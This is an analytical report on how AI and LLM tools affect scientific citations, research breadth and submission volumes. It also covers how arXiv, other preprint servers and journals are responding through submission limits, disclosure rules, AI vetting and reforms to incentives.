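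| Server | Books cited | Median age of references | Citation impact of references |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +14.1% | −0.436 years | −4.29% |
| bioRxiv | +7.81% | −0.222 years | −0.80% |
| SSRN | +2.50% (could be chance) | −0.422 years | −0.92% (could be chance) |
| All three | +11.9% | −0.379 years | −2.34% |

The overall fall in age is about four and a half months. The fall in citation impact is small and may result from the fall in age, because the team counted the citations each work had received by July 2024, and newer works had had less time to be cited. The last column therefore doesn't show that adopters turned away from well-known research, although it is evidence against a large shift towards it.

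The book figures needed cleaning because OpenAlex lists some conference papers as book chapters. The team checked 50 items listed as Springer Nature chapters by hand and found that 22% were conference papers. They then used Springer Nature's labels to remove such papers.

How the team grouped the data made a bigger difference. The estimated rise in books cited was 11.9% when they worked quarter by quarter, but 25.6% when they pooled each author's papers from before adoption and compared them with all the later ones. In the pooled comparison, references were also 0.505 years newer and 1.48% less cited. The direction of each effect was the same under both methods, but the size of the book effect is uncertain.

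Dating LLM adoption from a scientist's first flagged paper could distort these results too. Suppose a mathematician moves from pure theory to data analysis, where papers cite newer work and abstracts sound more like ChatGPT. If the detector flags one of the new papers, the newer citations that came with the change of subject will look like an effect of adopting an LLM.

### Comparing papers by the same author

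The supplement contains a stricter test, which compares LLM-assisted preprints posted after ChatGPT's release with others from the same field and month instead of using adoption dates. The researchers then controlled for team size and compared papers with the same first author and, separately, papers with the same last author. This rules out an author's lasting habits, such as citing textbooks, as an explanation for any difference.

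The table shows how LLM-assisted papers differed from the others, with the team's coefficients for books and citation impact converted into percentages. A dagger marks differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Server | Same field and month | Also same first author | Also same last author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books cited | arXiv | +8%† | +4% | +2% |
| Books cited | bioRxiv | +7%† | +1% | +1% |
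| Books cited | SSRN | +28%† | +7% | +5% |
| Median age of references, years | arXiv | −1.65† | −0.50† | −0.47† |
| Median age of references, years | bioRxiv | −0.55† | −0.25† | −0.27† |
| Median age of references, years | SSRN | −1.42† | −0.32 | −0.62† |
| Citation impact of references | arXiv | +2.2%† | −1.0%† | −0.6% |
| Citation impact of references | bioRxiv | −0.4% | −1.3% | −0.8% |
| Citation impact of references | SSRN | −5.3%† | −0.6% | −1.7% |

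Only the age result holds up well. It remains significant in five of the six same-author comparisons, though it is much smaller than in the first column. None of the six estimates for books is significant, and only one of the six for citation impact is. On arXiv, LLM-assisted papers actually cited slightly more famous work than other papers from the same field and month. Kusumegi and colleagues describe the results as consistent across datasets and specifications, which is fair for age but not for the other two measures.

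A real effect can still produce a result that isn't significant, especially since only authors with both kinds of paper contribute to these comparisons. But the book estimates also became much smaller. Among papers with the same last author, the margins of error on arXiv and bioRxiv rule out rises as large as the 14.1% and 7.81% in the adoption analysis.

One good argument supports the team. A scientist who searches the literature with an LLM may do so for every paper, while the detector flags only some of them. Both flagged and unflagged papers would then benefit from the wider search, so comparing them would hide its effect.

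### The study in *Nature*

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognize, from titles and abstracts, papers that used AI in the research itself. It identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. Experts checked a sample of the labels, and the model scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means finding every AI paper and flagging no others.

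The most common AI methods in the study include neural networks for analysing images and older statistical techniques for sorting data. Most of this AI does not write text, and in the study's preprint Hao and colleagues date the generative AI era only from 2023. A geologist who classified satellite images with a neural network in 2016 therefore counts as an AI user, while one who asked ChatGPT to write up fieldwork in 2023 probably doesn't.

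Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. These differences are much larger than those in the Cornell study, but they come from comparing different people, and here too scientists who publish more are more likely to be labelled AI users. If AI papers were spread at random at the overall rate of 0.75%, a scientist with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of having at least one, and a scientist with 100 would have a 53% chance. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

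To measure how much ground the papers cover, the researchers turned each title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers with similar content lie close together. They call the size of the area covered its knowledge extent:

knowledge extent = the largest distance from any paper in the sample to the sample's average position

For each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, compared the extents of the two samples, and repeated this 1,000 times. Across science, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. A single unusual paper can determine the largest distance, but AI research was also more concentrated on a second measure, based on how evenly the papers are spread.

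They then looked at whether papers that cite the same work also cite one another:

follow-on engagement = 2*k* ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of papers citing the original work, and *k* is the number of citations among them. Ten citing papers could have at most 45 citations among them, so five would give an engagement of 11%. Engagement was 22% lower around AI papers, or about four citations instead of five in this example. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular topic without building on one another's results, and some may duplicate them.

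A less worrying explanation for part of this is that the papers citing an AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those citing other papers. For example, a cardiologist and a dermatologist who both borrow the same method for reading images have little reason to cite each other.

Hao and colleagues attribute the concentration mostly to the availability of data. AI needs a lot of data, so scientists use it on questions where data already exist, and questions with little data may be neglected. The popularity of a topic's earlier work and its funding priority had almost no connection with where scientists used AI.

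The measurement doesn't establish the abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". It compares AI papers with an equal number of other papers, and AI papers make up less than 1% of the total. Adding them to the literature doesn't remove any topics. Science as a whole would narrow only if scientists dropped other questions to work on those that suit AI. That is plausible, but showing it would require evidence about what they stopped studying. Papers that share a method also tend to have similar abstracts, so a group chosen by any common method might look somewhat narrower than a random one.

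AI can also supply missing data. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, which otherwise take slow experiments to work out. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Scientists moved towards less-studied proteins, the opposite of what the *Nature* study would suggest. Hill and Stein have found no such shift in early drug development so far, and evidence from one tool in one field can't show whether AI widens or narrows research in general.

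### Do LLMs prefer famous papers?

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how LLMs choose references by themselves. They removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers presented at language-processing conferences in 2025. They gave six LLMs the sentences before and after each gap, along with details such as the paper's title, and asked for a new sentence citing the same number of real works. The models had not seen the papers in training.

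The works that LLMs cited to support a claim had up to 4.5 times as many citations as the works humans cited for that purpose. The gap was much smaller for works cited as a contrast or a rival approach, where two of the six models chose less-cited works than humans did. For these citations, all six models also chose older works than humans did, by 1.6 to 3.3 years on average.

The LLMs were less likely than humans to cite a paper's own authors or their direct co-authors. Among citations where the researchers could trace the connection, these made up 7% to 10% for humans and 0.5% to 1.6% for the LLMs. An LLM may therefore introduce scientists to the work of people they don't know, while still favouring well-known papers.

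The LLMs' citations were also less likely to dispute the cited work or contrast it with the citing paper. About 19% of the human citations did so, compared with 11% to 17% of the LLMs' citations. Giving one model live web search barely changed the tone of its citations.

The experiment probably overstates the effect on real papers, because scientists can reject an LLM's suggestions. The researchers could also match only 40% to 82% of the LLMs' references to a catalogue, compared with 87% of the human references, partly because LLMs invent references. They measured fame only for the matched works, and LLMs may cite famous papers more accurately than obscure ones.

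Other studies agree that LLMs favour highly cited work, but disagree about whether they favour newer or older work. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes experiments in which LLMs favoured highly cited, more recent work, while *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT favoured highly cited, older papers from well-known journals. Given this disagreement, it is hard to attribute the Cornell team's most reliable citation result, the newer references, simply to LLMs choosing what to cite. Authors may have used LLMs to search more widely and then made their own choices, or they may have used LLMs more often for papers on newer topics.

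The tools have also changed since Bing's chatbot. Newer ones such as ChatGPT Deep Research, Elicit and Ai2 Asta can run a series of searches and write a report with references. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) warns that such tools may affect which papers researchers cite. The Bing results from early 2023 are a poor guide to how these newer tools affect citations.

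### Can both findings be true?

Both findings can be true, because the Cornell study is about LLMs that help with searching and writing, while the *Nature* study is mostly about AI that analyses data. For example, a biologist could use ChatGPT to find an unfamiliar book and a neural network to study the same well-documented proteins that other biologists study.

Individual scientists can read more widely while their field as a whole narrows, even with a single tool. Suppose 100 scientists work on 100 different topics, and each cites 10 works on their own topic that nobody else cites, for a total of 1,000. Using an LLM then leads all of them to replace five of their references with the same five works, each on a different topic outside the original 100. Every reference list now covers six topics instead of one, but the number of works cited across the field falls to 505.

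The Cornell results give some reason to doubt that AI led scientists to cite the same works on a large scale up to mid-2024. If it had, adopters' references should have become more highly cited, because works that everyone cites collect many citations. On average, they didn't, though an average can miss convergence on a few works. A direct test would measure whether the reference lists of LLM-assisted papers overlap more than those of other papers in the same field.

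Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, found both narrowing and widening in the same papers. They analysed 69,209 articles in health informatics, the study of medical data and computing. LLM-assisted articles covered fewer topics each and stayed closer to the typical article on those topics, but they cited more works from a wider range of subjects. The researchers didn't compare articles by the same author, so the differences may come from the kinds of scientist who use LLMs. They also judged how typical an article was from its title and abstract, and an LLM can make two abstracts sound alike even when the research behind them is different.

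## How are journals and preprint servers responding?

Preprint servers and journals depend on volunteers to read submissions, which now arrive faster than the volunteers can handle. arXiv has tightened its rules several times since late 2025. Editors and critics have proposed larger changes, including AI referees and new ways of judging scientists' careers.

### How many more papers are there?

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of its latest limit. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two, so growth sped up from about 10% a year to about 40%. October 2026 set another record, with 42,152 submissions, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*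 (2026).

The second doubling came entirely after June 2024, when the Cornell data end. It is also larger than the study's published estimate can explain. If every author had posted 36.2% more papers, the September total would have risen from 20,569 to only about 28,000. The rest of the increase must come from newcomers, better AI tools or causes unrelated to AI.

Journals and conferences also report more submissions. Submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, have risen 42% since ChatGPT's release, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026). The editors analysed 6,957 submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. The Brighter Side's *AI is flooding peer review* reports that manuscripts with more signs of AI use had weaker prose and were rejected more often by editors. The editors say they reject most low-quality AI-assisted manuscripts,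 many at a deputy editor's first screening. Much of the extra work therefore falls on editors before peer review.

The increases in AI research look steeper, though the figures are second-hand. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica (2026) passed on reports that submissions to ACL, a language-processing conference, rose from about 10,000 in one cycle to more than 17,000 in the next. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* used to receive 500 papers about every 60 days and now gets that many every 19 days.

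The editors of *Learning, Media and Technology* expect more than 2,000 submissions this year, according to Belshaw's *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles* (2026). *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), in The Chronicle of Higher Education, mentions editors in applied linguistics and writing studies whose submissions doubled or tripled within a year. Editors with the largest increases are probably the most likely to talk about them, so these anecdotes don't show what is typical.

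Rising totals alone don't show that AI caused the increase. arXiv was growing long before ChatGPT, partly because more fields had taken up preprints. Resubmitted manuscripts also inflate the journals' figures, because a paper that three journals reject and a fourth accepts counts as a submission at all four.

AI is also a fast-growing research subject, so some of the new papers about it would exist even if their authors had written them without its help. In a report for the technology site 404 Media, Gault (2026) wrote that computer science submissions to arXiv had grown sixfold in two years. Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, gives that figure only for arXiv's AI category, which is almost certainly right. Total submissions only doubled, so computer science as a whole could have grown sixfold only if it had made up less than a fifth of them in 2024, when it was already arXiv's largest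 subject, or if other subjects had shrunk.

Still, AI tools are the most plausible explanation for the sudden acceleration after 2024. The *Organization Science* analysis is better evidence than a total count because it links signs of AI use to individual manuscripts.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at once. Moderators previously slowed down unusually prolific submitters at their own discretion. Boboris says that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, so moderators only had to deal with people who far exceeded it. arXiv calls the new rule a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

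September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait for days or weeks. arXiv also complains of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several papers.

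The limit could be working even though October's submissions set a record. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would be enough to reach that month's total. The average arXiv author in the Cornell data posted 2.38 papers in 2022, and someone posting at random at that rate would post three or more in a month only about once in 70 years. Real authors post in bursts, but the limit can still affect only a small minority. It could relieve moderators of their most troublesome submitters without reducing the total much. The total might also have been higher without the limit. Moderation times, and the number of September submissions from people over the limit, would be better evidence of its effect.

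Avasthi argues that the rule mostly fails to stop those it targets. arXiv counts only the person who submits the paper, and its guidance advises co-authors to coordinate who does so. A paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, can rotate submitters just as easily. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do the same. Avasthi says the limit will affect people such as a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work or a student posting thesis chapters. Scientists who write alone are the most likely to be affected, since they have no co-author to submit for them.

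Rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers that authors withdraw before publication do not. Avasthi fears that people will hold back unusual work because a questionable rejection by a moderator would use up half their monthly allowance. She also thinks preprint servers are meant for small or unfinished results.

One argument for the limit is that two papers a month is 24 a year, about ten times the average in the Cornell data. Counting only the submitter also avoids punishing people for having a busy co-author. If arXiv counted every author, a professor whose name was on ten papers in a month could block the work of eight students. *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, an article on the limit by the science journalist Cutts (2026), makes another case for it, that science may be better off if the most prolific people publish less.

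### arXiv's other rules

The limit follows three other changes, which Gault describes:

| When | Change |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | arXiv stops accepting computer science review articles and position papers that have not passed peer review |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author, where an academic email address used to be enough |
| May 2026 | arXiv announces one-year bans for researchers who submit AI slop |

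The Decoder reports that the first change was technically not a new rule, because arXiv had never officially accepted review and position papers. Moderators had let them in at their discretion. arXiv may extend the restriction to other fields if similar waves of AI-generated papers appear there.

arXiv also decided to require an English version of every paper. Moderators can't judge papers in languages they can't read, and papers in English reach more people, according to Physics Today. The announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within several weeks, which the administrators called record pushback. LLMs make translation much cheaper, so the requirement costs authors less than it would have a few years ago, but they still have to check the result.

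SocArXiv, a smaller server for the social sciences, began requiring authors to link an ORCID account, a standard identifier for researchers, citing record submissions and a large volume of AI-generated papers. It then paused new papers on AI topics for 90 days, with exceptions for empirical social science about AI in society and for papers that a peer-reviewed journal had already accepted. A topic ban is easy to enforce, but it also shuts out careful work on that topic and does nothing about AI-written papers on other subjects.

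### Should authors have to disclose AI use?

Many journals have required authors to disclose AI use since shortly after ChatGPT's release. arXiv asks authors to report significant use of text-generating AI and holds every author responsible for the whole paper. Disclosure lets readers decide how carefully to check a paper. It also gives researchers known examples of LLM-assisted writing, which Saad and Ting needed for their estimates.

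But many authors don't comply. The American Association for Cancer Research ran an AI detector on papers from its 10 journals and found that four times as many authors used AI as admitted it, according to a *Science* news report quoted in the forum thread *Anyone Seen AI submissions?*. Saad and Ting found a much wider gap in astronomy, 66 to one.

Editors don't always enforce disclosure rules either. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes three papers that reputable journals asked him to review within two months, all of which seemed to him largely or substantially AI-generated. Each journal required a disclosure, which was either missing or incomplete, and each declined to act when Munger complained. This is one referee's experience, and he judged the prose by eye. As his title suggests, editors could reject such papers for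 being bad, which wouldn't require proof that AI wrote them.

Editors also disagree about what authors should report about their use of AI. In APS's *AI Revolution or Revulsion?*, a discussion among editors at the Association for Psychological Science, one wanted authors to disclose every use, including proofreading. Another view was that authors should include their prompts only when these help readers interpret the work. Requiring disclosure of every use would affect many academics. According to Gavi's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?*, 28% of the 5,000 academics surveyed by *Nature* had used AI to edit their papers, but only about 8% had used it to write a first draft, translate a paper or summarize other articles.

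An AI disclosure rule that covered proofreading would now put a notice on most biomedical papers, and editors would learn little from it. A detailed statement is more useful. Avasthi, for example, opens her post on arXiv's limit by explaining that Claude, Anthropic's LLM, organized her grievances into a draft, which she then argued over and revised. But if referees mark down papers for disclosed AI help, authors do better by not disclosing it.

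### Can AI check the papers?

De Vaan told AIChE that the next step is to see whether LLMs can help identify the better and more rigorous papers. Avasthi wants arXiv to identify such papers instead of limiting submissions. In her proposal, authors would attach their data, code and a record of what AI tools did. Software would then test whether the statistics can be recalculated from the data and whether the figures match the data. arXiv would process papers with these materials quickly and hold the others for closer inspection.

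Some journals already use software for narrow checks. *Science* worked with the company DataSeer to check whether authors had shared their data and code, as its policy requires, according to *First Editorial of 2026* (Phelan, 2026).

Ananya (2026) described weaknesses in AI vetting tools in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, published in *Science News* in July. Sharma and colleagues found that LLM-assisted reviews gave weak papers higher scores, and Evans found that LLM judges agreed only weakly with scientists about research ideas.

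This is a bigger problem for judgments than for factual checks. Whether a cited work exists can be verified, and journals currently miss most invented references, so even a mediocre tool could help. A novelty score can't be checked against a known answer. Authors can also run a similar tool on their own drafts and revise until the score goes up, whether or not the research improves.

Even accurate checks would delay most papers if editors sent back every paper with a discrepancy like those that Schwartz and colleagues' LLM flagged. The tool would also need to pick out the errors that change a result.

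Many referees already use AI, sometimes against the rules. In March 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning rejected about 500 submissions because referees linked to them had used LLMs under a policy that banned it. These referees had to review other people's papers in return for submitting their own. One analysis estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 entirely, though the conference had never decided to allow such reviews.

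### Limits, fees and paid referees

Jessica describes a "review death spiral" in which overloaded referees make less reliable decisions, giving authors more reason to submit sloppy work that might be accepted by chance. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance per submission, the chance of at least one acceptance in six attempts is 47%. If overworked referees accept it 20% of the time, that chance rises to 74%. Each extra submission also takes up more of the referees' time, which makes their next decisions even less reliable.

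Limiting submissions makes each attempt more valuable, so authors have a reason to send only their best work. But a limit at one venue may move papers to another, and a joint limit would require venues to share records of rejected manuscripts.

Paying referees would compensate them for work that their employers often don't reward, and it might persuade more people to review. ICLR 2026 received 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews, so paying $100 a review would have cost $7.6 million, or about $390 per submission. Charging authors that much would discourage them from submitting weak papers, but it would also keep out scientists without grants, many of them in poorer countries. Payment could also attract referees who let an LLM write the review, so journals would have to check the reviews too.

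### Judging scientists on a few papers

Universities and funders could stop rewarding long publication lists. Bergstrom suggests judging tenure candidates on their five best papers, which would remove most of the reward for publishing additional mediocre ones. The Stockholm Declaration, an action plan that reformers drafted at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in June 2025, also calls for rewarding quality over quantity.

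Quantity would still matter under such a rule. Someone who publishes 50 papers has more chances to produce five excellent ones than someone who publishes 10, so researchers who use an LLM to publish more could still improve their best five. Committees would also have to read the five papers. If they looked only at journal names, candidates would have a strong reason to keep submitting to prestigious journals until one accepted their work.

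### Will readers rely more on famous names?

If readers fall back on an author's reputation or university, as Kusumegi and colleagues expect, scientists at less famous universities could lose what they gained from better English.

This could happen even if the editor is not prejudiced. In the earlier example, LLMs raise the share of strong papers that are polished from 80% to 95%, and the share of weak papers that are polished from 30% to 90%. Suppose 60% of papers from famous universities are strong, compared with 40% of those from elsewhere. The table shows the chance that a paper is strong, given only its polish and where it comes from.

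| Manuscript | Before LLMs | After LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Polished, famous university | 80% | 61% |
| Polished, elsewhere | 64% | 41% |
| Unpolished, famous university | 30% | 43% |
| Unpolished, elsewhere | 16% | 25% |

In an example with invented numbers, an editor in a hurry before LLMs should have preferred a polished manuscript from an unknown university to an unpolished one from a famous university, by 64% to 30%. After LLMs, the unpolished manuscript is slightly the better choice. Reading the papers properly gives an editor much better evidence than either polish or the university's reputation, but editors with long queues have less time to do it.

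arXiv's endorsement rule is a real example of gatekeepers relying more on personal connections. A doctoral student with a well-known supervisor can get an endorsement in an afternoon, while an independent researcher may know nobody to ask. The old rule depended on status as well, since it accepted anyone with an academic email address. The change affects who can post a paper and doesn't show that referees or readers have started to give more weight to famous names.

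ICLR's data can't show whether referees have come to rely more on status, because the conference hides authors' names from them. A better test would compare journals that hide names with journals that show them. If referees have come to rely more on status, the gap in acceptance rates between famous and less famous universities should have grown since 2022 at journals that show names, and grown less or not at all at those that hide them. Hiding names could also prevent referees from relying on status, though they can often find out who wrote a preprint with a quick search. It would help less at the first screening, where editors usually know who the authors are.

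### AI or career incentives?

Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, argues in *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), a July editorial, that AI is making publishing slower and more expensive. Publishers need people to check AI-generated papers thoroughly, which creates bottlenecks. He compares the situation to the ideas of Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer whose management methods used surveillance to make employees work harder and moved decisions from workers to managers.

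In an earlier post, *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, Thorp listed technologies that were supposed to save money or eliminate jobs, such as online courses, online journals and electronic health records. He wrote that none had done so. This history is a useful warning, but online distribution, through arXiv for example, did make it much cheaper to share papers. According to Phelan, Thorp also wrote in his first editorial of 2026 that AI would let scientists do more if they chose the right uses for it.

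Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal and teaches medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, is more concerned with the papers themselves. In October 2026 she wrote in *The Atlantic* about AI-assisted work throughout journal submissions. She said in Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of sheen" while "the underlying argument isn't quite there". Her experience fits the Cornell team's account of polished but weak papers, but she is only one editor, and editors can't easily tell how many good papers had AI help they didn't notice.

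Other writers blame the career system. The blogger sphelps argues that science had a "slop problem" decades before LLMs because scientists get jobs and grants for publishing, whether or not they report their results faithfully. Requarth (2026) argues in *AI won't fix a broken system* that faster tools can't solve a problem caused by bad incentives. Belshaw objects that the remedies in a *Learning, Media and Technology* editorial focus on individual authors, which he calls "punching down". He would have preferred more criticism of publishers and the pressure to publish.

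Publishers have mixed interests. According to *AI Slop Risks Future Discovery* in Issues in Science and Technology, commercial publishers package scientific articles for training AI models and use AI to check the integrity of papers, but are also highly vulnerable to AI slop. Munger reports that some editors told him they couldn't act on missing disclosures, and he blames their corporate publishers.

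Faster writing explains the acceleration in submissions better than career incentives alone do. Scientists were already under pressure to publish between 2016 and 2024, when arXiv's submissions grew by about 10% a year, and nothing suggests that this pressure increased enough to cause growth of 40%. But faster writing doesn't explain why scientists use the time they save to write more papers instead of better ones. Career incentives probably explain part of that, although the model by Duede, Bergstrom and colleagues shows that scientists might make this choice even without those incentives.

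Journals could test whether career incentives are the main reason submissions have risen by comparing researchers at different career stages. If they are, submissions should have risen most among people seeking their first permanent job and least among full professors, who have no further promotion to seek. Early-career scientists also adopt AI writing tools faster, so the comparison would have to be between people who use LLMs about equally.
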